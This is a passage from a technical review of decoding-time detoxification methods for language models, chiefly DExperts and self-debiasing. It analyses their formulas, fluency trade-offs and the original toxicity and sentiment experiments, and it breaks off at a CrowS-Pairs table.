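Schick and colleagues decided against simply telling the model that the following text contains no threats, because language models handle negation badly. A phrase like "not racist" also puts the word "racist" into the context, which can prime a model to write racist text. Self-debiasing avoids both problems. Its description of the unwanted text contains no negation and is meant to prime the model for that text. The description is left out of the context that supplies the usual probabilities, so the priming does not affect them.

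For the point about negation they cite Kassner and Schütze (2019), *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. Kassner and Schütze took statements with a missing word, inserted "not" or a similar word, and compared the words that several models put in the gap. The models ranked candidate words almost the same way with and without the negation. BERT, a Google model, completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", with slightly higher confidence for the second. Priming also had a strong effect. When the word "Talk?" came before "Birds can", BERT's first choice changed to "talk". But after training on labelled examples, BERT classified statements, negated or not, as true or false with 100% accuracy.

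None of those models was a GPT-2, and the missing words were facts. In *PREADD*, Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) tested the argument directly on toxicity, using OPT-6.7B, a model without instruction training. They put one of two sentences in front of each prompt. The first described the text to follow as containing negative stereotypes, threats, sexual content or profanity, and the second was the same sentence with a negation. With the negated sentence, they let the model write as usual. With the other, they subtracted the sentence's effect by squaring each token's probability without the sentence and dividing the result by its probability with the sentence. This is the DExperts formula with only an anti-expert and α = 1, except that the anti-expert is the base model with a different prompt.

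| Average toxicity score | Random prompts | 1,000 most toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.152 | 0.375 |
| Told not to write toxic text | 0.200 | 0.441 |
| Toxic text encouraged and subtracted | 0.134 | 0.299 |

Telling the model to avoid toxic text made it more toxic, as the priming argument predicts. Pei and colleagues found the same pattern for gender bias, which they measured by the model's choice of pronouns for people in different occupations. Bias rose from 0.201 to 0.254 when they told the model to avoid stereotypes, and fell to 0.157 when they encouraged stereotypes and subtracted the effect. Their formula differs from that of self-debiasing, so the experiment supports subtraction in general but provides little evidence about Schick and colleagues' particular penalty. *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2024) later applied subtraction to instruction-tuned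 chat models. It subtracted a multiple of the logits that a model produces under a harmful system prompt, which made the models' answers safer.

Instruction-tuned models can often follow a request to avoid something, which weakens the case for subtraction, but they still make many mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models negated versions of questions they had answered correctly, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" The models repeated their original answer, here "Madrid", in 37% to 71% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it originally.

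Priming seems to be the smaller part of the problem in such models. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts and told it not to use the natural answer to each one. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% when that probability was 0.8 or more. The instruction raised the word's probability, as priming would, in only 27% of the cases where it failed and in 13% of those where it worked. In most failures, it lowered the probability, but by too little. Rana studied single words, and an attribute such as racism is harder to define, but the result suggests that "not racist" would often be too weak an instruction even where it doesn't backfire.

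### Limits of the algorithm

Schick and colleagues acknowledge that self-debiasing filters out some harmless words. The algorithm penalises any token that the description makes more likely, whether or not the token has anything to do with toxicity. If the description changes the probabilities at all, it must make at least one token more likely, because the probabilities add up to 1 with or without the description. Suppose the prompt is "The meeting starts at" and the description raises the probability of "noon" from 0.30 to 0.31. At λ = 50 the penalty factor is 0.61, so if no other token becomes more likely, "noon" falls from 30% to about 21%.

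Another limit is that the algorithm uses only the text to the left of the next token. "They should all be" can lead to "paid more" or to a call for violence, and at the word "all" there is no way to tell which. Self-debiasing may therefore penalise the beginning of a harmless sentence, or allow a word that later leads to abusive text and can't then be changed. Self-diagnosis avoids this problem because it evaluates the whole text, but it can only do so after the text has been written.

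The amount of computation also grows with each attribute. Avoiding all six Perspective attributes takes seven runs of the full model for every token. The code does these runs in parallel, which saves time, but they still take about seven times as much computation as the unsteered model. DExperts needs three runs however many kinds of unwanted text the anti-expert was trained on, and two of them can use much smaller models. A single self-debiasing description could name several attributes, as the one by Pei and colleagues does. But the six-adjective question that did so badly in Wang and Chang's test suggests that a model like GPT-2 might not handle a long list well.

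## What the formulas imply for fluency and context

Both methods can damage a text even when every model in them works as intended. The formulas show what kinds of damage are possible and how large they can get, but not how often they happen, which depends on the probabilities that real models produce.

### How far DExperts can raise an unlikely token

DExperts multiplies each base probability by a power of the ratio between the expert's and the anti-expert's probabilities, and this ratio has no upper limit. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 2%, the expert finds it ten times as likely as the anti-expert does, and the ratio for all other tokens is 1. The steered probability is then

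0.02 · 10^α / (0.02 · 10^α + 0.98)

The probability is 17% at α = 1, 67% at α = 2 and 97% at α = 3.2. Liu and colleagues use α = 2 to reduce toxicity and α = 3.2 to control sentiment. The probability passes 50% at about α = 1.7, and near that point a small change in α has a large effect. This sensitivity may contribute to attribute collapse, a sudden loss of fluency at high steering strength.

More generally, a token with base probability p ends up above 50% if its ratio raised to the power α exceeds (1 − p)/p, again with all other ratios at 1. At α = 2, a token at 2% needs a ratio of 7, and a token at 0.1% needs a ratio of about 32. Since the expert's probability can't exceed 1, a ratio of 32 is only possible if the anti-expert gives the token about 3% or less. The largest boosts therefore go to words that are rare in toxic comments, whatever makes them rare. *PromptCD* (2026), which compares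 a model's predictions under one prompt for wanted behaviour and another for unwanted behaviour, describes the same risk. A token that is extremely unlikely under the unwanted prompt can get a high score even if it makes no sense.

Truncating the base model's distribution first removes the worst candidates, but a token at 2% will often remain in the nucleus, and much rarer tokens can too. Suppose the base model gives one token 89% and a hundred others 0.11% each. The nucleus must hold at least 90%, so it contains the top token and ten of the others. If one of those ten has a ratio of 30, DExperts raises it from 0.11% to 52% at α = 2.

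*Contrastive Decoding* (2022) scores tokens by the ratio of a stronger model's probability to a weaker one's. It uses a different cut-off, keeping only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. This would remove all hundred tokens in the example, and it would keep a token at 2% only if the top token were at 20% or less. PromptCD applies the same kind of rule. Neither cut-off limits the ratio, though, so a token that passes can still rise to 97%.

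Raising a token's probability from 2% to about 96% doesn't necessarily make the text less fluent. Dozens of words fit after "My neighbour is", so most of them have a low probability even though a sentence with any of them reads normally. Fluency suffers only if the base model gave the token 2% because it fits badly. Variety will fall in either case, because about 24 of 25 continuations would begin with the same word.

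### What self-debiasing can and cannot change

Self-debiasing never directly raises a token's probability, and rescaling leaves the odds among the unpenalised tokens unchanged. Schick and colleagues see this as the main advantage over an instruction such as "The following text is not racist". That instruction makes "the sun is shining" a less likely continuation, even though the phrase has nothing to do with racism, because people wouldn't introduce a remark about the weather that way.

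Self-debiasing can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 100, because every penalty factor lies between 0.01 and 1. At α = 2, DExperts reaches that factor when the expert gives a token 10 times the probability that the anti-expert does.

Self-debiasing measures differences in probability, so it penalises rare tokens lightly but can penalise common ones too heavily. The table compares the factor by which each method multiplies a token's probability before rescaling. For DExperts, the first two columns stand for the expert's and the anti-expert's probabilities.

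| Usual probability | Probability with the description | Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | DExperts, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 4% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.08 | 0.83 |

In the first three rows the token becomes four times as likely, and DExperts treats all three alike. Self-debiasing's light penalty in the first row matters because a language has many insults, each of which may be rare. If fifty of them each rise from 0.1% to 0.4% under the description, their total rises from 5% to 20%, but self-debiasing lowers it only from 5% to 4.3%.

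The last row shows the opposite error. A common word's probability rises by five percentage points, perhaps for reasons unrelated to toxicity, and self-debiasing cuts it from 50% to 8% if no other token's probability rises. With the same probabilities and a base probability of 50%, DExperts would reduce it only to 45%.

Self-debiasing harms fluency most when it penalises nearly every token that fits the context. If tokens holding 95% of the probability are all multiplied by the minimum factor of 0.01, their combined weight falls to 0.0095. After renormalisation, the share held by the other tokens rises from 5% to 0.05 / 0.0595, or 84%. Many of those tokens are likely to come from the unreliable tail of the distribution.

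With a single description this is almost impossible. A token reaches the floor only if its probability rises by at least 4.6/λ, and tokens that already hold 95% of the probability can gain only five percentage points in total. It would take a single token at 95%, a rise to almost 100%, and a λ of at least 92. If that token rose as far as possible, the other tokens' share would grow from 5% to 39% at λ = 50 and to 8% at λ = 10.

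Using several descriptions removes this protection, because self-debiasing compares each token's usual probability with its highest probability under any of them. Suppose two tokens have 47.5% each, and the description of toxicity raises one to 57% while the description of threats raises the other to 57%. Each gain of 9.5 points is enough to reach the floor at λ = 50, so the other tokens' combined share rises from 5% to 84%. Schick and colleagues used six descriptions at once on RealToxicityPrompts, but they also used beam search, which would tend to choose the most probable of the remaining tokens and is safer than drawing one at random.

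Self-debiasing barely penalises tokens that are almost certain, because the prompt that encourages unwanted text can raise their probability only slightly. At λ = 10, a token at 98% can't fall below about 97.6% if it is the only one penalised. In one failure that Schick and colleagues report, the prompt broke off in the middle of an angry remark quoted from a police report. GPT-2 XL continued it with a death threat repeated three times, and the wording was the same with and without self-debiasing. The small penalty could explain this, since the next word is often nearly certain once a text is in a loop.

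### What it could mean to ignore the context

Every model in DExperts and self-debiasing takes the prompt and the text written so far as input, so when steered text drifts off topic, the reason isn't that the method literally ignores the context. A fixed list of word scores, by contrast, applies the same scores at every position. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) argues that such a list therefore can't give flexible control without hurting quality.

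Liu and colleagues hid part of the context in one experiment, which used DExperts to rewrite sentences. The base model was BART, which can reconstruct a given sentence. BART received the original sentence, but the expert and anti-expert received only the part of the new version written so far. When they steered the rewriting towards negative sentiment, a sentence about cats playing with yarn became one about cats playing with "rotten cereal". Liu and colleagues describe this test as preliminary and say that rewriting needs more work.

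When a model continues a prompt, a steering method can neglect context in three subtler ways. It may not weigh its correction against what the prompt calls for, it may correct with the same strength at every step, and it may make each choice without accounting for the words that come later.

Some prompts call for an unpleasant word. Suppose the base model continues "The defendant admitted that he had called her a" with "liar" at 60%, "thief" at 28% and "taxi" at 4%. If the anti-expert finds "liar" and "thief" five times as likely as the expert does, and both find "taxi" equally likely, DExperts raises "taxi" from 4% to 53% at α = 2. "Called her a taxi" is grammatical but makes little sense as a confession. The formula includes the base model's preference for an insult, but it divides the base probabilities of both insults by 25 whether the prompt has many good harmless continuations or none.

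Self-debiasing has no term for this either, but its user can leave out a description that doesn't suit the text. Schick and colleagues give the example of crime fiction, where a user might allow violent language but still discourage other attributes.

The strength of steering is also constant, since DExperts applies the same α to every token and self-debiasing applies the same λ. The effect still varies, because a ratio of 1 in DExperts or a difference of zero in self-debiasing changes nothing. But a ratio doesn't show how reliable it is. Probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001 have the same ratio as 0.4 and 0.2, so at α = 2 DExperts multiplies the token's weight by four in both cases, even though the first ratio may reflect only noise. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of DExperts and related methods in *CoGATE*, and propose ignoring an expert when its predictions are uncertain.

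### Choosing one token at a time

The formulas adjust each word without accounting for the words that may follow it. This is the hardest of these problems to see, because it can arise even if every ratio is sensible. For example, suppose the prompt "My neighbour is a" has two possible next words, "complete" and "retired", and the base model, the expert and the anti-expert all give each word 50%. After "complete", the base model and the anti-expert both give "idiot" 90% and "stranger" 10%, while the expert gives "idiot" only 30%. After "retired", all three models give "teacher" and "nurse" 50% each.

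At α = 2, the weight of "idiot" is 0.9 × (1/3)², or 0.1. But "idiot" is the only word in the base model's nucleus, so rescaling turns this weight into a probability of 100%. DExperts chooses "complete" half the time, and "idiot" always follows. The last column of the table shows what would result from applying the formula to whole texts, with the same truncation.

| Continuation | Base model | DExperts, token by token | Formula applied to whole texts |
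|---|---|---|---|
| complete idiot | 45% | 50% | 9.1% |
| complete stranger | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| retired teacher | 25% | 25% | 45.5% |
| retired nurse | 25% | 25% | 45.5% |

In this example, steering makes the insult slightly more likely than it was before, while the whole-text version makes it much rarer. The difference comes from the totals by which DExperts divides at each step. If W(x) is the weight that the formula gives to a whole text x, and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the totals at each step, the text's probability under DExperts is

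W(x) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

A small total means that the formula gives little weight to all the available continuations. Dividing by the total removes this information, so DExperts too often chooses opening words that have few good continuations. The total was 0.1 after "complete" and 1 after "retired", so "complete idiot" gets ten times too much probability relative to the other two.

DExperts can damage fluency when every natural continuation of an opening is toxic, because it may then have to finish the sentence with one of the few odd words that remain.

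The example is less favorable to DExperts than a typical case. An anti-expert that often writes "complete idiot" would probably give "complete" a higher probability than the expert does, and DExperts would then avoid the word. A model's probability for the next token is a sum over everything the model might write afterwards, so DExperts takes some account of later text and can steer away from "her" before any violence appears. But it has no way to check whether the three models give probability to the same continuations.

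Writing one token at a time does not in itself cause this. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) proves that a model can reproduce any distribution over texts token by token if each step uses the total probability of all texts that share a given beginning. *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (2022) proves, for texts of limited length, that only one set of next-token probabilities matches a given distribution. In the example, the right probability for "complete" is 9.1%, but nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for real texts.

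Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, give a clear example of openings with no good continuation. They had a Llama model continue "The Fed says" without any word longer than five letters. When they blocked only tokens that would immediately break the rule, the model wrote "mortg" and "infl", which fit the limit but can't be completed as the intended words without exceeding it.

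Sequential Monte Carlo, the proposed remedy, writes several texts in parallel. After each step it weights every unfinished text by how easily it could continue, then copies texts with high weights and drops others. For a product of models, the weight at each step is the sum of the multiplied probabilities, which ordinary sampling divides by to make them add up to 1. Suppose ten texts continue "My neighbour is a", five with "complete" and five with "retired". The first five get a weight of 0.1 each and the others a weight of 1, so "complete" has 0.5 of the total weight of 5.5, or 9.1%, which is the correct share.

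Beam search also keeps several unfinished texts, and Schick and colleagues say it partly makes up for the short-sightedness of self-debiasing. But it searches for the most probable text, which is often very short. With a large beam, Lew and colleagues got "no" as the entire continuation.

Chan and colleagues measured how sequential Monte Carlo affects accuracy and speed when it combines two differently prompted copies of a model. Multiplying the copies' probabilities token by token gave Microsoft's Phi-4 an accuracy of 26.2% at sorting words, and sequential Monte Carlo with ten parallel texts raised it to 28.5%. In a separate timing test with a Llama model, the time per answer rose from 1.9 to 4.6 seconds. They tested only tasks with a right answer, not open-ended writing.

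There is evidence that correcting the distribution can make open-ended writing worse. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied truncation, which has the same flaw because it rescales at every step. They proved that the gap between the step-by-step and whole-text distributions can grow in proportion to the length of the text. They then compared ordinary truncated sampling with an approximation of the whole-text version, using Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their main measure was MAUVE, which scores how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing.

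The whole-text version did worse in most settings. With the largest model and a 90% nucleus, it scored 0.11, against 0.51 for ordinary sampling. Its texts were shorter and more repetitive, and often contained stray symbols or pieces of code. Gareev and colleagues explain this partly by the high probability that language models give to repetitive text. When text repeats itself, nearly all the probability lies inside the nucleus, so the total at each step is close to 1 and dividing by it barely raises the text's probability. More varied text has lower totals and gains more from the division, so the distortion happens to favour better writing.

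Their experiment had no expert or anti-expert, and the totals in DExperts can vary far more than with truncation alone. A whole-text version of DExperts would avoid dead ends such as "complete idiot", but its text might well be less fluent.

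## The original experiments on toxicity, sentiment and fluency

The first results on how often steering does this kind of damage come from the two 2021 papers. Liu and colleagues write that DExperts controls a text's attributes "without sacrificing generation fluency or diversity". Schick and colleagues are more cautious about self-debiasing, acknowledging that strong settings raise perplexity, but they found that human readers rated the steered text no worse than the original. In both papers perplexity rose while human ratings of fluency mostly held steady or improved, so the claim that steering preserves fluency needs to be checked against perplexity and human ratings separately.

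### DExperts on non-toxic prompts

For their main test, Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 non-toxic prompts at random from RealToxicityPrompts. GPT-2 Large wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. They looked at how toxicity and fluency changed together and chose α = 2 as a compromise between the two.

The DExperts paper reports the same test on several other methods. DAPT was GPT-2 trained further on the least toxic 2% of a large collection of web pages. GeDi used the model and settings that its developers recommend. PPLM was run on only 1,000 of the prompts because it is so slow. Another method used the non-toxic expert by itself, without the base model.

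| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
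| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, medium experts | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.51 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

With the large expert and anti-expert, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to 12.8%. If every prompt carried the same risk, the chance of a single continuation being toxic would have fallen from about 2.9% to 0.5%.

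DExperts raised output perplexity by 27%, from 25.45 to 32.41, but still did better than competing methods. GeDi more than doubled the perplexity and left more toxicity. DAPT had almost the same perplexity as DExperts, but nearly three times the toxicity probability. This is good evidence that DExperts reduced toxicity more than GeDi and lost less fluency, though it did lose some.

Some of the 27% rise in perplexity probably doesn't mean the text got worse. OpenAI trained GPT-2 XL, the scoring model, on the same web pages as GPT-2 Large, so it tends to assign high probability to GPT-2 Large's usual output. A method that moves the text away from that output can raise perplexity even if the new text is just as good. The DAPT result also suggests this, because DAPT doesn't change the decoding step and its perplexity still rose by 23%.

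An average can also hide serious failures. If 99% of the continuations kept a perplexity of 25.45 and the other 1% became gibberish with a perplexity of about 720, the average would be 32.4, the same as for DExperts. The average therefore can't distinguish a slight change in every text from one broken text in a hundred, which would be much worse for users.

The claim about diversity is better supported. Dist-3 fell only from 0.85 to 0.84, and Dist-1 stayed at 0.58. With an anti-expert alone, however, Dist-3 fell to 0.73, so the 25 continuations of a prompt shared more phrases. Perplexity also doubled, to 52.02. This is a little surprising, because this version of the formula favours the base model's most likely tokens, which should make the text more predictable. Dividing by the anti-expert's probabilities probably outweighed this effect by making tokens that are rare in internet comments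 more likely.

The size of the experts mattered too. The smallest pair removed the most toxicity but raised perplexity by 50%. Liu and colleagues don't explain why. Small models may give noisier probability ratios, though the sentiment results below don't fit that explanation well.

### How fair the comparison was

PPLM barely reduced toxicity in this test, although it had worked well for Gehman and colleagues. They generated fewer continuations per prompt, but that isn't enough to explain the gap. Liu and colleagues had to retrain PPLM's classifier to fit a larger model and chose PPLM's settings on a sample of twenty prompts, so they may have tested a weak version of it. GeDi's recommended settings include a penalty on repeated words, which makes the wording less predictable and could account for part of its perplexity of 60.

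Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the published continuations with a newer version of Perspective API and generally got lower toxicity scores. Except for DAPT, which now looked less toxic, the older methods stayed in nearly the same order, so the comparison between DExperts and GeDi still holds.

A more important limit is that this test included no toxic prompts, because Liu and colleagues wanted to study users who get harmful text without expecting it. For 48% of the prompts, unsteered GPT-2 wrote nothing toxic in 25 attempts. The perplexity of 32.41 is therefore an average that includes many texts needing little or no correction, and fluency could suffer much more where the model is very likely to write something abusive.

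DExperts also reduced the toxicity probability of GPT-3 Ada from 0.515 to 0.111, about the same level as for GPT-2. This is strong evidence that the experts don't have to share the base model's training. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained experts on five different amounts of text. About 650 comments were enough to match GeDi's toxicity, and toxicity fell further as they added text, up to 10.24 million tokens. They published no fluency scores for either experiment, so neither shows whether using a different base model or training the anti-expert on little text makes the writing worse.

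In a recent replication, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) used the original small experts to steer GPT-2 Small. The text was repetitive and unnatural at α = 2, so they lowered α to 1.5 and added a penalty on repeated words.

### What readers thought of the detoxified text

Liu and colleagues then compared DExperts with each of GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi on 120 of the non-toxic prompts. They used two continuations per prompt from each method, which gave 240 pairs for each comparison and 960 in total. For each pair, three crowdworkers chose which text was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more topical, or rated the two equal.

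The DExperts paper reports that readers found DExperts as fluent as unsteered GPT-2. They judged DExperts to be the less toxic of the two 10% more often than they judged GPT-2 to be. This effect may look small next to the fall in toxicity probability because most unsteered continuations of harmless prompts are also harmless, so in many pairs neither text was more toxic than the other.

*ReproHum #0927-03* (Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2024) reports that 30% of the original fluency judgements favoured DExperts over GPT-2, and that the most common answer was that the two were equal. In separate comparisons, more readers favoured DExperts than GeDi or PPLM, but fewer favoured it than DAPT. This ranking roughly follows the perplexity scores, at least for GeDi and DAPT.

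The finding of equal fluency has a margin of error. Each rival received 720 judgements. If about 30% favoured each side, a gap of up to six percentage points could be due to chance, even on the generous assumption that the three judgements of each pair are independent. The test rules out a large loss of fluency on these prompts, but it could easily have missed a small one. Dinkar and colleagues repeated the test with new raters and couldn't reproduce the result, partly because their raters agreed so little with one another.

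One of the published samples shows what a small loss of fluency might look like. The prompt describes a woman who kisses a man and takes pictures with him in a photo booth, and it ends with "and watched him". Unsteered GPT-2 continues with a sex scene in a bathroom. At α = 2, DExperts continues with him playing the drums on a roof with his band, then moves in the same sentence to another occasion, when his girlfriend visited and woke him. The drumming fits the prompt well enough, but the second half is grammatical only in pieces and doesn't connect to the first.

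### Steering sentiment, with and against the prompt

The sentiment experiments are a harder test of coherence, because some of the prompts pull in the opposite direction to the steering. Liu and colleagues collected 100,000 sentence openings of four to ten words and punctuation marks from web pages and had GPT-2 Large continue each one 25 times. A classifier then labelled every continuation as positive or negative. From the results they built three sets:

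- 5,000 neutral prompts, with 12 or 13 positive continuations out of 25
- 2,500 negative prompts, with none
- 2,500 positive prompts, with 24 or 25

The steering strength was 3.2 or −3.2, depending on the direction of steering. One of the rival methods was CTRL, a language model trained to follow a label at the start of the text. In this case the label was for product reviews with a rating of either five stars or one. The table gives the percentage of continuations that the classifier labelled positive.

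| Method | Towards positive: neutral prompts | Towards positive: negative prompts | Output perplexity | Towards negative: neutral prompts | Towards negative: positive prompts | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50.0 | 0.0 | 29.28 | 50.0 | 99.1 | 29.28 |
| DAPT | 77.2 | 14.2 | 30.52 | 33.3 | 87.4 | 32.86 |
| CTRL | 61.8 | 18.9 | 43.79 | 37.6 | 79.1 | 35.94 |
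| PPLM | 52.7 | 8.7 | 142.11 | 39.1 | 89.7 | 181.78 |
| GeDi | 86.0 | 26.8 | 58.41 | 8.7 | 39.6 | 84.11 |
| Sentiment expert alone | 79.8 | 43.8 | 64.32 | 24.3 | 61.7 | 65.11 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7 | 4.4 | 46.00 | 34.1 | 93.8 | 44.23 |
| DExperts, large experts | 94.5 | 36.4 | 45.83 | 3.8 | 36.0 | 45.91 |

DExperts could make nearly all continuations of neutral prompts either positive or negative. It was far less reliable when steering against the prompt's sentiment. When it steered toward positive text after negative prompts, about 64% of the continuations were still negative, though unsteered GPT-2 had produced no positive continuations of these prompts.

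Perplexity rose by 57%, from about 29 to about 46, roughly twice the relative increase in the toxicity test. This is hard to reconcile with the phrase "without sacrificing". Liu and colleagues describe the choice of α as a trade-off and say they stopped at 3.2 because further losses of fluency brought smaller and smaller gains in sentiment. They report one perplexity for each direction, covering all the prompts, so their figures don't show how much more fluency is lost when steering against a prompt's mood.

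DAPT barely raised perplexity, but it turned only 14% of the negative prompts positive. The positive expert did best on those prompts, at 43.8%, by steering almost everything towards films. A few extreme continuations caused PPLM's very high average perplexity, and the average for DExperts could hide similar failures.

In the sentiment test, larger experts were better at steering text against the prompt, but they also raised perplexity. With small experts, DExperts turned 31.6% of the negative prompts positive at a perplexity of 42.08. The large pair had produced more fluent text in the toxicity test, so larger experts do not consistently improve fluency.

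The sentiment classifier was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the DExperts models, which could favour DExperts. GeDi was trained on a different collection. Liu and colleagues retrained GeDi on the shared reviews to check this, and its control of sentiment got one or two percentage points worse. So GeDi's training data doesn't explain the gap between the two methods, though a classifier that wasn't trained on those reviews would have been a fairer test.

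Crowdworkers also compared the methods on 90 prompts, 30 from each set, which gave 1,200 pairs with three judgements each. When DExperts steered negative prompts towards a positive continuation, they rated its text more fluent and more topical than that of every other method, including unsteered GPT-2. The perplexity scores would suggest the opposite. The ratings are also evidence against the idea that steering against a prompt must make a text stray from its topic.

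This result can be read in several ways. GPT-2 XL may give a low probability to a hopeful turn in a gloomy sentence, even if a person would find it natural. Readers also judged sentiment, fluency and topicality for the same pair, so a preference for the pleasanter text may have affected their answers on fluency and topicality. And the sample was small, with only 60 pairs for each rival in this part of the test.

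In the other direction, from positive prompts to negative continuations, readers thought DExperts achieved the intended sentiment better than GPT-2, CTRL, DAPT and PPLM in 62% to 78% of judgements. GeDi came close on sentiment, but its fluency and topicality were much worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to turn a positive opening negative than the reverse, and add that readers may find the negative turn unexpected.

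At α = −3.2, DExperts' continuation of "Trust in automation can only evolve from" begins "bad thinking: automation will fail because its logic is incoherent". The continuation is grammatical and stays on the subject, but it doesn't fit the opening. The opening leads the reader to expect an explanation of where trust comes from, and the rest of the sentence is an argument against trusting automation.

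### Self-debiasing on the most difficult prompts

Schick and colleagues tested toxicity on the opposite kind of prompt, the 1,225 in the "challenging" subset. GPT-2 XL wrote one 20-token continuation for each, using beam search that kept three unfinished texts at a time. They used self-debiasing against all six Perspective attributes at once. The table gives the percentage of continuations that scored at least 0.5, with perplexity on Wikitext-2 in the last column.

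| Method | Toxicity | Threat | Average of six attributes | Reference perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unsteered | 61.1 | 16.2 | 39.4 | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7 | 11.3 | 28.8 | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 34.7 | 7.8 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5 | 6.7 | 17.6 | 21.4 |
| Self-debiasing with keywords, λ = 100 | 36.9 | 8.9 | 22.3 | 19.5 |
| Word filter | 44.5 | 15.4 | 27.2 | – |
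| Word filter and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 36.5 | 11.7 | 22.2 | – |
| DAPT | 51.5 | 12.7 | 32.8 | 18.8 |
| DAPT and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 40.8 | 10.1 | 25.0 | 18.9 |

At λ = 10, the average rate fell by more than a quarter, while perplexity rose by only 0.1. Raising λ from 10 to 50 lowered the rate by another 8 percentage points and increased perplexity by 1.6. Raising it from 50 to 100 lowered the rate by only 3.2 points and increased perplexity by 2.2. At λ = 100, nearly three in ten continuations were still toxic.

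At the strongest setting, perplexity was 22% higher than without steering, which means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct next word in a Wikipedia article fell from 5.7% to 4.7%. Schick and colleagues attribute this to the harmless words that self-debiasing penalises by mistake.

That increase isn't comparable with the 27% for DExperts, because it measures how much worse the model predicts human writing. It may also understate the loss of fluency in actual use. Schick and colleagues gave the model passages of up to 992 tokens. One sentence about unwanted language probably changes the probabilities for the next word much less at the start of a long encyclopaedia article than in front of a short, aggressive prompt, and a smaller change means a smaller penalty.

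On the same prompts, a list of 403 banned words reduced unwanted text about as much on average as self-debiasing at λ = 10, but hardly reduced threats. DAPT, with 10,000 clean documents as training text, removed less unwanted text than self-debiasing at λ = 10 and raised perplexity more. Adding self-debiasing to either method cut the average rate of unwanted text by about another fifth. Self-debiasing worked better with full descriptions than with short keywords such as "rude" and "racist". The keywords at λ = 100 left more unwanted text than the descriptions did at λ = 50, with slightly higher perplexity.

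### What readers thought of the self-debiased text

Schick and colleagues also had three crowdworkers judge the continuations of 100 challenging prompts, with and without self-debiasing at λ = 100, the setting with the highest perplexity.

| Percentage of judgements | Unsteered | Self-debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 83.3 | 87.0 |
| Coherent | 86.3 | 91.0 |
| Toxic | 39.0 | 19.7 |
| Average of six attributes | 25.2 | 12.7 |

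The steered text scored slightly higher on both fluency and coherence, but with 300 judgements on each side, either gain could be due to chance. If the judgements are treated as independent, the fluency results are consistent with anything from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about nine. The ratings therefore show no sign that self-debiasing harmed the text, and a severe loss is unlikely, but there is little reason to believe that it improved GPT-2's writing.

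This is the best evidence in either paper on fluency for prompts that strongly invite abuse. However, the text was generated with beam search, and random sampling might have produced less fluent results. The questions were also fairly easy to satisfy, since dull or repetitive text can be grammatical and on topic.

In one published sample, unsteered GPT-2 follows "continues spewing" with "hate" and then repeats a homophobic insult. With steering at λ = 10, it writes "his venom", which fits just as well, and moves on to a speech without insults. In another sample at the same setting, the steered text is about a boxer and contains "he's a big shot", followed by "I'm not a big shot". This text is harmless and somewhat pointless, but Perspective API gave it a 76% probability of being a threat.

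Perspective API generally flagged more continuations than the crowdworkers did. On the same 100 prompts, averaged over the six attributes, it flagged 43.8% of unsteered continuations and 19.7% of steered ones, while the crowdworkers flagged 25.2% and 12.7%. Self-debiasing cut the rate by about half on both measures, so its relative effect is more trustworthy than any of the absolute rates.

### Stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs

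Perspective API doesn't measure biases such as those about gender or age, so Schick and colleagues used CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ in a few words, and one expresses a stereotype more strongly, as in "fat people can never really be attractive" and the same sentence about thin people. The score is the percentage of pairs for which a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, and an unbiased model would score 50.

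The test uses masked language models, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. Schick and colleagues used two sizes of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, and set λ to 50. They treated one kind of bias at a time, now describing the text as discriminating against people because of, for example, their religion. The table gives the scores before and after self-debiasing for six of the nine categories and for the whole collection.

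| Category | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
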